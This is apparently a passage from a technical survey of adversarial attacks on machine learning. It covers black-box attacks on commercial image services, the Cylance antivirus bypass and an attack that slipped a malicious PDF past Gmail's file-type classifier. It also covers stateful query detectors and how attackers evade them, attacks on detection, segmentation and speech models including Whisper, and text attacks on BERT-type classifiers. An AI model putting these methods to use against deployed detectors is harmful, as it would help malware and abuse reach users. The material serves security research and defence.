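Most of the attacks described so far ran against models on the researchers' own computers. A company that sells access to a model hides the model's parameters, may charge for each answer and can close a customer's account, so an attack that works in the laboratory may fail against a deployed service.

### Commercial image classifiers

In the first tests on commercial platforms, researchers attacked models they had created for the purpose. For *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) uploaded 50,000 MNIST digits to MetaMind, an online service that trained a network on them and returned only labels. They trained a surrogate on those labels and attacked it with FGSM at ε = 0.3. They also attacked models hosted by Amazon and Google. The MetaMind test was properly blind because the researchers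 could not see how the service trained its network, but digits are easy to attack and no customer depended on the results.

In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016), Yanpei Liu and colleagues altered photographs to fool public ImageNet networks, then submitted them to Clarifai's commercial image-labeling service. In 2018 Ilyas and colleagues attacked another image-labeling service, Google Cloud Vision. As in their label-only attack, they started from a photograph of the target class, a dog. The final image looked like a group of skiers, but the service labeled it "dog" with a score of 91%. This was a single example, and the attack allowed a large perturbation (ε = 0.1).

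Two later studies tested more images. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) combined 20 surrogate models with a few queries to Google Cloud Vision. Mao, Fu and colleagues' *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) used only transfer to attack services run by Google, Amazon, Baidu and Alibaba.

| Target | Year | What the attacker used | Queries to prepare the attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
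| MetaMind, digits | 2016 | Labels, starting from 100 handwritten digits | 6,400 | 78.7% misclassified |
| Amazon, digits | 2016 | Labels | 800 | 96.2% misclassified |
| Google, digits | 2016 | Labels | 800 | 88.9% misclassified |
| Clarifai | 2016 | Surrogates only | None | 76% of targeted ensemble examples got unrelated labels, 18% got labels close to the target |
| Google Cloud Vision | 2018 | Top labels and their scores | Not reported | One picture got the target label |
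| Google Cloud Vision | 2022 | 20 surrogates and the service's answers | 2.9 per image | Top label changed on 91% of 100 images |
| Four cloud services | 2022 | Surrogates only | None | 6.4% (Alibaba) to 23.2% (Google) misclassified on average |

The two 2022 results for Google, 91% and 23.2%, use different definitions of success. In the test that produced the 91% figure, an attack succeeded if the top label changed. Google usually returns about ten labels, so an attack could succeed by moving "mammal" above "dog". Mao and colleagues counted an image as misclassified only if no label matching its true class scored above a threshold. They also averaged over 180 combinations of surrogate and attack, many of them weak, to represent an inexperienced attacker. FGSM's misclassification rate was about seven points higher than PGD's, which matches the laboratory finding that a one-step attack can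 transfer better.

Some reported success rates are much higher. *Adversarial Examples Versus Cloud-based Detectors* (2019) tested four attacks, one using only simple image processing, and reported success rates of 59%, 78% and 100% for three of them against Google's pornography detector. But Wu, Rowlands and Wahlstrom (*Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks*, 2025) attacked cloud services directly and concluded that black-box attacks work less well there than research papers suggest. They blame common mistakes that make the attacks look more efficient than they are.

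### How does a service differ from a laboratory model?

A service may resize, crop or compress an image before classifying it, and the attacker usually doesn't know how it does this. Suppose an attacker raises one pixel's value by 8 and lowers its neighbor's by 8. If the service halves the resolution by averaging neighboring pixels, the two changes cancel out.

Processing an image before it is classified can stop some attacks but not others. In a 2026 study of ballot classifiers, Acharya and colleagues printed 32,000 altered ballot bubbles, scanned them and removed the scanning noise with another network. Square Attack had cut one ResNet's robust accuracy to 0.4% on the digital images, but after printing and scanning, the ResNet classified every altered image correctly. An L1 attack that used a surrogate trained on scanned images still lowered the same network's accuracy to 60.4%.

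The study tested eight models, but not in a real election. US election systems have not fully adopted machine learning for reading ballots, and the attack requires both query access to the classifier and control of a ballot printer.

A service's answers can also be harder for an attacker to use. Google Cloud Vision returns a varying number of labels from an unpublished list, with scores that do not add up to 1. If the attacker's target label is not among them, the attacker has no score to improve. It can even be difficult to tell whether an answer is wrong. Amazon's service labeled a handwritten zero "text", "number" and "symbol", which is reasonable but matches none of the ten digit classes.

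Query fees are a bigger problem for researchers, who need many images to measure a reliable success rate, than for a criminal who needs only one. In 2018 Clarifai charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500. At that price, the median attack by Ilyas and colleagues would cost about $113 if the attacker saw the top label's score, and nearly $6,500 if the attacker saw only labels. *Projection & Probability-Driven Black-Box Attack* (2020) limited its test on Google Cloud Vision to 50 images because of the cost.

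A company can also replace its model at any time, which may stop existing adversarial examples from working. It can limit the number of queries per account or withhold the model's outputs from outsiders. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that network intrusion detectors are not designed for outsiders to query.

### Products that attackers can study

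Some products run on the user's own computer, where an attacker can study them without paying for queries or risking an account. In *AdVersarial* (2018), Florian Tramèr and colleagues attacked perceptual ad blockers, which recognize ads by their appearance. A website's owner can download one of these blockers, compute its gradients and then choose the exact pixels that visitors see. The researchers fooled all seven ad detectors they tested. In the Percival browser, an altered ad stayed on the page while the browser removed two harmless boxes. Even without an attack, Percival missed 30% of ads in its developers' own test on Facebook, described in *Percival* (2019).

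In July 2019 the security company Skylight Cyber announced that it had bypassed Cylance's antivirus product, which used machine learning to score files. Its researchers reverse-engineered the product and found that the model gave much safer scores to files containing certain text from a video game. Adding that text to malware changed the verdict for all ten of the most common malicious programs of May 2019 and for close to 90% of a larger sample of 384. The attack needed no gradients and was much like adding good words to spam. Cylance then released a fix.

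*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) used gradients to attack Gmail. Gmail sends each attachment to a scanner that specializes in its file type, which it identifies partly with a neural network called Magika. If Magika misclassifies a malicious PDF as another type of file, the attacker doesn't have to evade the PDF scanner. Google had published Magika's parameters, so the researchers had white-box access. Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of each file, and changing 13 of them without breaking the file made it misclassify seven common formats 90% of the time.

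With Gmail's permission, the researchers then sent a malicious PDF through the whole system to a second account of their own, and it arrived. They sent only one file, chosen because popular antivirus scanners already missed it. It had no file extension, so some recipients' computers might not have opened it. The test shows that the weakness was real, but not how often the attack would succeed against the full system.

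Keeping Magika's parameters secret did not protect it enough. When the researchers retrained Magika from a different random starting point, examples with ten changed bytes made on one copy fooled another only 35% of the time, compared with about 90% when the attacker had the target's parameters. But training more surrogate models restored most of the attack's success. Google instead deployed a version that scrambles the input with a secret key before classifying it. A well-equipped attacker who changed 50 bytes fooled this version 20% of the time.

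### Detecting an attack from its queries

Query attacks submit many slightly different versions of the same input, which ordinary users seldom do. A stateful detector stores past queries and looks for this pattern. Steven Chen, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner proposed one in 2019 that works as follows:

1. A neural network turns each image into a short list of numbers, called an encoding. Training gives slightly altered copies of an image similar encodings.
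2. The service finds the k stored queries from the same account whose encodings are closest to the new one, and averages their distances.
3. If the average is below a threshold, the service flags the query and can close the account.

With k = 50, a user who uploads the same photograph twice does not set off the alarm, because the other 48 or more neighbors are far away. An attack that needs thousands of queries soon fills the history with near copies.

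This detector does not connect queries from different accounts. Blacklight, by Huiying Li and colleagues, compares each query with those of all users. It rounds the pixel values, computes a hash (a short digital fingerprint) for each of many overlapping stretches of the image, and stores a small selection of the hashes. Two images that share many hashes are almost certainly near copies. Looking up hashes in a table is much faster than measuring the distance to every stored image. In its developers' tests, Blacklight detected all eight attacks, often after a handful of queries.

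Both detectors have to store records of past queries. If a service stores 50 hashes of 32 bytes for each query and receives ten million queries a day, the records take up 16 gigabytes per day. Deleting old records saves space but shortens the period over which the service can recognize an attack. The detectors can also raise false alarms, for example when an honest user sends near copies by uploading a burst of photographs or successive frames of a video. A false alarm rate of 0.1% would flag 10,000 of those ten million queries even if every user were honest.

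Stateful detection does little against transfer attacks, which may need only one query, and attackers who expect it can often defeat it. In 2023, Ryan Feng and colleagues adapted existing query attacks to evade several stateful detectors, raising the attacks' success rates from almost 0% to almost 100% on several datasets. These detectors still stop standard attacks, but their original tests do not show how well they resist an attacker who knows about them.

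Edoardo Debenedetti, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr argued in 2023 that researchers also count queries in the wrong way. A spam filter or malware detector exists to catch bad inputs, and a query that it flags can lead to a closed account or a closer inspection, while one that it accepts costs almost nothing. A better measure of an attack's cost is:

cost = c × (all queries) + b × (flagged queries)

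Here c is the price of each query and b is the extra cost of each flagged query. Suppose c is $0.002 and b is $1, the price of a new account. An attack with 1,000 queries, 500 of them flagged, costs $502. An attack with 5,000 queries, 100 of them flagged, costs $110, although the usual measure, the number of queries, would make it look five times as expensive.

Debenedetti and colleagues found that existing label-only attacks make many flagged queries. Their own versions of these attacks made 1.5 to 7.3 times fewer flagged queries, but often needed many more queries in total. Making fewer flagged queries does not help an attacker against a general image-labeling service, where no label is a reason to suspect the user.

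### What do real attackers do?

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argue that real attackers use simple tactics, and that security staff therefore give defenses against adversarial examples low priority. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and found no incidents involving adversarial examples or gradients.

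Apruzzese and colleagues also obtained data from a security company's phishing detector. In July 2022 the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 phishing pages, which experts had to check by hand. Most were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers examined a small subset of the others and found tricks that had been known for decades. Similarly, participants in a 2021 contest had to get phishing pages past a hidden detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing.

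The design of real systems also discourages query attacks. Facebook's spam detection has several layers, and the first ones block high-volume attacks. The final decision combines results from several layers and comes after a delay, so a spammer gets little immediate feedback from any one model.

This evidence does not prove that attackers never use gradient attacks, and the presentation of the 2022 paper includes the caveat "We cannot prove it (yet)." An incident database contains only what someone noticed and reported. If an adversarial example gets malware past a detector, the victim sees an infection, but few victims have reason to investigate how the attacker chose the altered bytes. The phishing data come from actual attacks, but they cover only pages the detector was uncertain about. A successful gradient attack could make the detector confident that a page was harmless, and that page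 would never have reached the experts.

More recent statements add little. *A No-Defense Defense* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of an intruder using gradients, but it cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this and includes no new search.

The best reason to believe that gradient attacks are rare is that attackers have easier options, as the Cylance bypass and the phishing contest show. That does not mean the models would withstand gradient attacks. In the Gmail test, gradients may have been the easier route, because misdirecting a file took less work than hiding malware from a specialized scanner.

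The balance could also change as attacks become easier to carry out. Apruzzese and colleagues stress that human effort is a large part of what an attack requires, yet none of the 88 attack and defense papers they reviewed measured it. Language-model agents can already break some published defenses on their own, so the expertise needed for gradient attacks is probably becoming easier to obtain.

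## How do the attacks change for object detection, segmentation and speech recognition?

An image classifier returns one label per image. An object detector returns a list of labeled boxes, a segmentation model labels every pixel, and a speech recognizer outputs a sentence. An attacker can still make small changes to pixel values or sound samples, so gradient attacks such as PGD still apply, but they need a loss that covers many outputs at once.

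### Object detectors

A common type of detector works in three stages:

1. It proposes a few hundred candidate boxes that might contain an object.
2. It gives each candidate a score for every class.
3. It removes duplicates by non-maximum suppression (NMS), which keeps the highest-scoring box of a class and discards others of that class that overlap it too much.

The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Two 10-by-10 boxes, one shifted sideways by 2 pixels, share 80 of the 120 pixels they cover, so their IoU is 0.67.

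Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, attacked all the candidates together. Their method, DAG, assigns each candidate n a wrong label and minimizes:

Σ (logit of the true class for candidate n − logit of its assigned wrong class)

At each step, the sum includes only the candidates the detector still classifies correctly. The attack stops when none are left, or after 150 steps.

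Altering the image changes which boxes the detector proposes, and the detector may classify the new boxes correctly. Xie and colleagues therefore loosened the filter on proposed boxes by raising its IoU threshold from 0.70 to 0.90. This increased the number of boxes from about 300 to about 3,000 per image, so that any new box would probably be close to one they had already attacked.

Mean average precision (mAP) measures, on a scale of 0 to 100, how well a detector's boxes and labels match the real objects. Adversarial perturbations lowered one detector's mAP from 69.1 to 5.9. When the rows and columns of the perturbations were shuffled, the mAP was 68.7, so the drop depended on the pattern of the perturbations and not just their size.

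Other attacks choose what kind of error to cause. *TOG* (2020) defines three by the list of detections the attacker wants:

- **Hiding objects.** The target is an empty list, and the attack lowers the loss for that target.
- **Inventing objects.** The attack takes the detector's original output and raises the loss on it, which produces many false objects.
- **Mislabeling objects.** The target keeps the original boxes but changes their labels. In an example from *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (2020), every stop sign becomes an umbrella.

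*Daedalus* (2019) fills the output with extra boxes by attacking NMS. It raises the boxes' confidence so that they pass the first filter, then shrinks them and moves their centers apart. With an IoU threshold of 0.5, NMS would discard one of the two 10-by-10 boxes above. If both shrink to 2 by 2 around the same centers, they no longer overlap, and NMS keeps both.

Success rates for these attacks depend on the definition of success. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection* (2024) cites work that counts a hiding attack as successful only if it removes every box in the image. An attack that hides nine of ten pedestrians would fail by that standard.

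### Segmentation and the pixels that are already wrong

The simplest attack on a segmentation model runs PGD on the cross-entropy loss averaged over all pixels. This is inefficient because the gradient mostly makes wrong pixels more wrong. The slope of a pixel's loss with respect to the correct class's logit has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct class. A pixel with p = 0.9 contributes a slope of 0.1, while one that is already wrong, with p = 0.01, contributes 0.99. An attack on a classifier avoids this problem because it has only one label to change.

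DAG, which also works on segmentation, drops the wrong pixels from the loss. But some of them then become correct again, because nothing in the loss keeps them wrong. Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *SegPGD*, instead give correct pixels a weight of 1 − λ and wrong ones a weight of λ, which grows over the T steps of the attack:

λ = (t − 1) / 2T

In a 100-step attack, λ is 0 at the first step, 0.25 at step 51 and 0.495 at the last. The attack concentrates on correctly classified pixels at first, and by the last step it weights them and the misclassified pixels almost equally.

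Croce, Singh and Hein (2023) changed the loss in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*. One of their attacks uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Its slope shrinks to zero as a pixel becomes confidently wrong. When the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, 0.5 or 0.01, the slope's size is about 0.034, 0.137 or 0.023, so pixels close to changing label count most. Two other attacks use cross-entropy on correct pixels only, and one of them gives rare classes more weight. All three start with twice the allowed perturbation size and reduce it in stages. The combined attack, SEA, runs all three and keeps the result that is worst for the model.

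These attacks overturned earlier claims of robustness. The table shows results for one adversarially trained model, DDC-AT, on the PASCAL VOC photographs, with L∞ perturbations of up to about 8/255. The score is mean IoU (mIoU), which measures how much the predicted and true regions of each class overlap, averaged over the classes. Gu and colleagues measured the first four rows, and Croce and colleagues the last two.

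| Attack | mIoU |
|---|---|
| None | 75.9% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 28.5% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 19.0% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 10.5% |
| SegPGD, 300 steps | 1.3% |
| SEA, three attacks of 300 steps | 0.0% |

Croce and colleagues also trained more robust models, starting from robust ImageNet classifiers. One labeled 71.7% of pixels correctly under SEA at 8/255, compared with 92.7% on clean images.

In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024) ran ten attacks on each image and argued that even these models are not significantly robust. Background makes up 74% of the pixels in their test set, so a model that labeled everything "background" would score 74%. On the other pixels, the smaller of the two models they tested fell from 86.4% to 53.0%.

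Under attack, the model's mIoU fell from 72.1% to 32.8% when Halmosi and colleagues pooled the pixels of all images, as is usual, but from 74.1% to 13.2% when they scored each image separately. Pooling hides the loss of small objects. Suppose a model finds all 10,000 pixels of a bird in one photograph and none of the 100 pixels of a bird in another. The pooled IoU for birds is 99%, while the average over the two images is 50%. In the predictions they show, small birds disappear and a large one mostly survives. The separate scores may exaggerate the effect, since labelling even one pixel as a class that is absent from an image gives that class a score of zero there. The model is somewhat robust, but mainly for large objects.

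### Erasing one class from every scene

An attacker may prefer a subtler error than mislabeling everything. In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation*, Metzen, Kumar and colleagues (2017) built one perturbation that removes pedestrians from the network's prediction for any street scene and leaves the rest unchanged. For each training image, they took the network's prediction and replaced every pedestrian pixel's label with that of the nearest non-pedestrian pixel. They then adjusted the perturbation by following the gradient towards these edited predictions, averaged over 1,700 images.

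Pedestrians cover few pixels, so a perturbation made with an unweighted loss mostly preserved the background and hid only 41% of pedestrian pixels in new images. When each pedestrian pixel counted 9,999 times as much as a background pixel, the perturbation hid 92% of pedestrian pixels and kept 86% of the background labels. No pixel value changed by more than 10 on a scale of 0 to 255.

A second perturbation made the network output the same unrelated street scene for every image. On new images, 91% of pixels matched that scene. When added to images for a different network, PSPNet, the perturbation still caused errors, cutting the IoU with the true labels from 75.8% to 8.8%, but it mostly failed to produce the attacker's scene, with an IoU of only 9.5%.

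*The Vulnerability of Semantic Segmentation Networks to Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Driving* (2021) considers such perturbations for a car camera running at 20 frames per second. The attacker would still need to control the camera's digital output.

### Why speech needs an alignment loss

A speech recognizer receives thousands of sound samples per second and returns a much shorter text. DeepSpeech, a network that Mozilla released in an open version, divides a recording into 50 frames per second. For each frame, it gives probabilities for 28 symbols: the letters, a space and a blank. The software produces the text by merging repeated symbols and then deleting the blanks.

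An attacker knows which sentence they want but not which frame should produce which letter. Connectionist temporal classification (CTC), the loss used to train DeepSpeech, adds up the probabilities of every sequence that reduces to the sentence, so the attacker doesn't have to choose one. With three frames and "–" for the blank, five sequences reduce to "ab": aab, abb, ab–, a–b and –ab. If a, b and the blank each have a probability of 1/3 in every frame, each sequence has a probability of 1/27, so the total is 5/27 and the loss is −ln(5/27), or about 1.69.

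Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, used this loss to make DeepSpeech output chosen sentences. Their attack minimizes:

‖δ‖₂² + c · CTC loss for the target sentence

The attack on DeepSpeech limits how loud the perturbation δ may be, and lowers the limit after each success. In a test on 100 recordings, with ten wrong target sentences for each, DeepSpeech returned the exact target sentence every time.

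### How loud is the perturbation?

Carlini and Wagner measured loudness in decibels relative to the original recording:

20 · log₁₀(largest value in δ / largest value in x)

The perturbations averaged −31 dB relative to the original recordings. If a recording peaks at 10,000 on the 16-bit scale of a sound file, a perturbation at −31 dB peaks at about 282, or 2.8% of the recording's peak. Carlini and Wagner compare this to the difference between a person talking and the background noise in a quiet room.

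| What DeepSpeech hears and returns | Average distortion | Share of the original's peak |
|---|---|---|
| Speech, returned as another sentence | −31 dB | 2.8% |
| The same, with an improved loss | −38 dB | 1.3% |
| Classical music, returned as a sentence | −20 dB | 10% |
| Speech, returned as 50 characters per second | −18 dB | 13% |
| Speech, returned as silence | Below −45 dB | Under 0.6% |

The improved loss avoids the same wasted effort as in segmentation. If the target is "ABCD" and the network already returns "ABCX", making the A more certain still lowers the CTC loss. The improved attack takes the timing of each symbol from a successful CTC attack and stops optimizing a frame once its target symbol has the highest score. However, it works reliably only when the software picks the most likely symbol in each frame. When the software compared many sequences, the result was often close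 to the target but not exact.

### Hiding sound behind sound

A quiet perturbation can still be audible in a pause or at a frequency where the speaker's voice is weak, so auditory masking is a better guide for the attacker than peak loudness. In an example from *Dompteur* (2021), a loud tone at 1 kHz means that other sounds at nearby frequencies must be louder for people to hear them. MP3 compression relies on the same effect, and *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (2018) used it to make perturbations less noticeable.

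Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, calculated a masking threshold for each frequency in each short stretch of a recording. Their attack on Lingvo, a recognizer from Google, has two stages:

1. Find a small perturbation that produces the target sentence, with a limit on its largest value.
2. Remove that limit, and penalize the perturbation wherever it rises above the masking threshold.

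If the threshold at some frequency is 40 dB, a perturbation of 45 dB there adds a penalty of 5, while one of 35 dB adds nothing. The attack increases the penalty's weight when the recording still fools Lingvo and reduces it otherwise.

All 1,000 adversarial recordings produced their target sentences. In a listening test, people reported noise in 19% of clean recordings, 23% of masked recordings and 66% of recordings made with Carlini and Wagner's method. When listeners heard a clean and a masked version side by side, they picked the clean one as more natural 66% of the time, against 50% for guessing. It is therefore fair to call the masked noise "imperceptible" when a recording is heard alone, but a careful listener who also hears the original can sometimes detect it.

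### Whisper

OpenAI trained Whisper, released in 2022, on hundreds of thousands of hours of speech, and it works well in ordinary noise. It produces its transcript one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so an attacker can use cross-entropy on each token instead of CTC. In *There is more than one kind of robustness*, Olivier and Raj (2022) ran PGD with perturbations 35 dB below the speech, or 1.8% of its L2 length. They measured the word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and extra words and can exceed 100%.

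| Whisper version | Clean | White noise as strong as the speech | PGD at 35 dB | Targeted attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 5.8% | 93.2% | 103% | 82.3% |
| Small | 2.0% | 52.0% | 75.4% | 52.9% |
| Large | 1.6% | 32.6% | 45.3% | 82.4% |

The adversarial perturbation did more damage than white noise with about 56 times its amplitude. Larger versions of the recognizer were more resistant, but the small version was no more resistant than a similar recognizer trained on far less data.

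The last column is less certain, partly because it comes from only 17 recordings and one target sentence. Olivier and Raj say they counted an attack as successful only if the speech was at least 30 dB stronger than the perturbation, but the average difference for the large version was 26.6 dB, so they cannot have applied this rule throughout.

Another attack targeted the step in which multilingual versions of Whisper identify the language. Thirty steps of PGD, with a perturbation 45 dB below the speech, pushed the error rate for Armenian and Lithuanian above 100%.

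Whisper ends each transcript with a special token. In *Muting Whisper* (2024), Raina, Ma and colleagues trained a 0.64-second sound that makes Whisper produce this token immediately. Playing this one sound before the speech left the transcript empty for over 97% of recordings. The attack adds a clip instead of making a small perturbation to the speech itself. For smaller versions of Whisper, *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (2025) made the clip less audible while keeping most of its effect.

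### Why do audio attacks transfer badly?

Most of these attacks need the recognizer's parameters. In *A Multiversion Programming Inspired Approach to Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018), recordings that fooled DeepSpeech did not fool Kaldi, another recognizer. *The Faults in our ASRs* (2020), a survey, found that the few attempts to transfer gradient-based audio attacks had mostly failed. But *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) argues that such transfer is feasible, and *Towards the Transferable Audio Adversarial Attack via Ensemble Methods* (2023) improved transfer by attacking three recognizers at once.

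The length of the target sentence is probably one obstacle to transfer. If each of 20 characters independently had a 90% chance of transferring, the whole sentence would transfer only 12% of the time. *Towards the Transferable Audio Adversarial Attack via Ensemble Methods* also attributes the difficulty to irregular decision boundaries.

But length cannot explain why attacks that only try to cause errors also fail. *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026) generated adversarial recordings using recognizers trained with CTC. The recordings transferred well to other CTC models, but four attacks left Whisper-small's word error rate within about 1.5 points of its clean rate of 4%. The paper attributes Whisper's resistance to its architecture.

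*Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) reports successful transfer in the opposite direction, from Whisper-small to the CTC models HuBERT and Wav2Vec2, and also to other sizes of Whisper. Its attack alters a set of speech features and generates a new recording from them, instead of adding a small perturbation to the original sound. The two results are compatible, because Whisper may be a better surrogate than the CTC models, or changes to speech features may transfer better than changes to individual audio samples.

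## How do the attacks change for text, graphs and tables?

An attacker can slightly change a pixel or a sound sample and still have a valid image or recording, but text, graphs and tables rarely allow such small changes. There is no word a tenth of the way from "good" to "great", a link between two accounts either exists or doesn't, and a loan application fails the bank's checks if its monthly payment doesn't match its amount. A gradient step can therefore end at a point that matches no real input. It is also hard to define a "small" change, because swapping one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

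### Swapping characters

Some classifiers read text one character at a time. They represent each character as a one-hot vector, a list of zeros with a single 1 marking its place in the alphabet, so replacing a with b moves the 1. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, treated the loss as linear, as FGSM does, and estimated the effect of a swap as:

change in loss ≈ ∂L/∂x_b − ∂L/∂x_a

Here x_a and x_b are the entries for the two characters at that position. If the gradient is 0.2 for "d" and 1.5 for "P", replacing "d" with "P" should raise the loss by about 1.3. A 200-character text with a 70-symbol alphabet has 13,800 possible swaps, and one backward pass estimates the effect of each. The estimates are rough because the gradient is reliable only for small changes, while a swap changes one entry from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1. HotFlip therefore recomputes the gradient after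 each swap and uses beam search, which keeps the ten most promising texts at every stage.

One attack targeted a classifier that sorts AG News articles into four topics. Changing "mood" to "mooP" in an article about Soweto moved its label from "World", at 57% confidence, to "Sci/Tech", at 95%. When allowed to change up to 10% of the characters, the attack produced a wrong label with at least 90% confidence on more than 90% of articles. People's median accuracy fell only from 87.5% to 85.7%, since readers mentally correct misspellings. The classifier doesn't correct them, and when "local" became "loral", the closest words in its internal representation included "moral" and "coral".

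To protect the meaning, HotFlip allowed a swap only if it produced a word outside the vocabulary. This rule probably also makes the changes easy for a spelling checker to find. Replacing whole words avoids misspellings but can change the meaning. When Ebrahimi and colleagues required each new word to have a similar meaning and the same part of speech, they fooled a movie-review classifier on only 41 reviews, 2% of those it had classified correctly.

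### Replacing words with synonyms

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, reported far higher success with TextFooler, which needs only the model's scores:

1. Delete each word in turn and record how far the score of the correct class falls. If deleting "contrived" lowers it from 0.95 to 0.60, the word's importance is 0.35.
2. Take the most important word, skipping function words such as "the", and list up to 50 words with similar embeddings. (An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word, and words used in similar ways have similar embeddings.)
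3. Discard candidates with a different part of speech.
4. Put each remaining candidate into the sentence, and discard it if a second network, which compares whole sentences, finds the new sentence too different.
5. If any candidate changes the label, choose the one that keeps the sentence most similar, and stop. Otherwise, keep the candidate that lowers the correct class's score most, and move on to the next word.

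The table shows results on MR, a collection of one-sentence movie reviews labeled positive or negative. BERT is a pretrained language model that Google released in 2018.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 78.0% | 2.8% | 14.3% | 123 |
| Recurrent network (LSTM) | 80.7% | 3.1% | 14.9% | 126 |
| BERT | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |

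The ranking in the first step matters a lot. When the researchers replaced the same share of words but chose them at random, BERT's accuracy fell only to 68.3%. But ranking requires one query per word before the attack changes anything. *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (2025) identifies this as a handicap on long texts. On news articles averaging 885 words, TextFooler needed 4,403 queries against BERT.

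### Do the altered sentences keep their meaning?

In one of Jin and colleagues' examples, "contrived situations" became "engineered circumstances", which is a fair paraphrase. Other replacements were much worse. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) found in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* that TextFooler had turned a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT classified the new sentence as negative, and a person might well do the same.

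Morris and colleagues proposed that an altered text should meet up to four conditions, depending on the attacker's situation. It should keep its meaning, introduce no grammatical errors, stay close to the original character by character, and not look altered. They asked people to rate whether the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The TextFooler attack averaged 3.28, and an earlier attack based on a genetic algorithm averaged 2.70. A grammar checker found more errors after the attack in 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of the earlier attack's.

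Jin and colleagues had reported much better human ratings for their own attack, with a similarity score of 0.91 out of 1 on MR. They had asked raters whether two sentences were *similar*, and Morris and colleagues point out that people may say yes when only a few words differ, even if those words reverse the meaning. The two groups also rated attacks on different models.

Morris and colleagues then ran TextFooler with a grammar checker and stricter similarity thresholds, chosen to match human judgments. Its success rate against BERT on MR fell from 86.6% to 10.6%, while the average meaning score rose from 3.37 to 4.18. On four other datasets, success fell from 85–95% to 5–15%. The limit on word similarity mattered most, since removing it alone raised success on MR to 52.9%.

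TextFooler had reported higher success than the genetic attack because its checks were looser. When both attacks faced the same stricter checks, the genetic attack succeeded more often, by 12.0% to 10.6%, but it needed 4,432 queries on average, compared with 27 for TextFooler.

The 10.6% figure shows that most of TextFooler's reported successes depended on changes that readers would not accept as equivalent. It does not measure how robust BERT is to rewording in general, because the attack replaces only single words, and a threshold strict enough to exclude bad replacements probably excludes some good ones too. A spammer also may not care about grammar.

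Attacks on text can still change its meaning. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) reports that human judges found only 7% of its altered texts kept their original meaning, while 63% had changed meaning and 30% were nonsense. Nearly all of these texts were generated to fool an adversarially trained model, which may have required more drastic edits.

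### Distracting sentences and universal triggers

An attacker can also leave the original text alone and add to it. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, attacked models that answer questions by selecting a phrase from a Wikipedia paragraph. Their AddSent attack works as follows:

1. Change the question's key words. "What city did Tesla move to in 1880?" becomes a question about Tadakatsu in 1881.
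2. Choose a fake answer of the same type, such as "Chicago".
3. Combine them into a statement: "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881."
4. Have people correct the grammar and reject any sentence that contradicts the true answer, then add the sentence that misleads the model most to the end of the paragraph.

The paragraph still says that Tesla went to Prague, but models often answer Chicago. Across sixteen published models, the average F1 score, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, fell from 75.4 to 36.4. A version of the attack that added ten words of optimized gibberish lowered the average F1 score of four models from 75.7 to 6.7.

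People's scores also fell under AddSent, from 92.6 to 79.5, but part of this drop came from ordinary human mistakes, because the test used the worst result from up to five versions of each paragraph. With one randomly chosen sentence added to each paragraph, people scored 89.2.

Jia and Liang describe these models as overly stable because they fail to react to a meaningful change, from Tesla to Tadakatsu. Jacobsen and colleagues later found the same kind of fault in image classifiers.

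AddSent writes a new sentence for each question. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for a short sequence of words that works on any input, the text equivalent of a universal perturbation. They start with "the the the" in front of every text in a batch and average the gradient over the batch. For each position, they then choose the vocabulary word with embedding e′ that minimizes:

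(e′ − e) · ∇L

Here e is the current word's embedding and L is the loss for the attacker's target label. This is HotFlip's estimate applied to embeddings. Repeated replacements produced the phrase "zoning tapping fiennes", which cut a classifier's accuracy on positive movie reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%.

In SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, a model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. For pairs where the second sentence follows from the first, adding the single word "nobody" to the start of the second sentence cut one model's accuracy from 89.5% to 0.03%. The accuracy of a second model, which was not used to find the word, fell from 90.9% to 0.5%. Of all the words in the training data's second sentences, "nobody" had the strongest statistical link to contradiction, so the models had learned a shortcut from the data. But a reader might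 take "nobody" as a negation, so some of these answers may not be errors.

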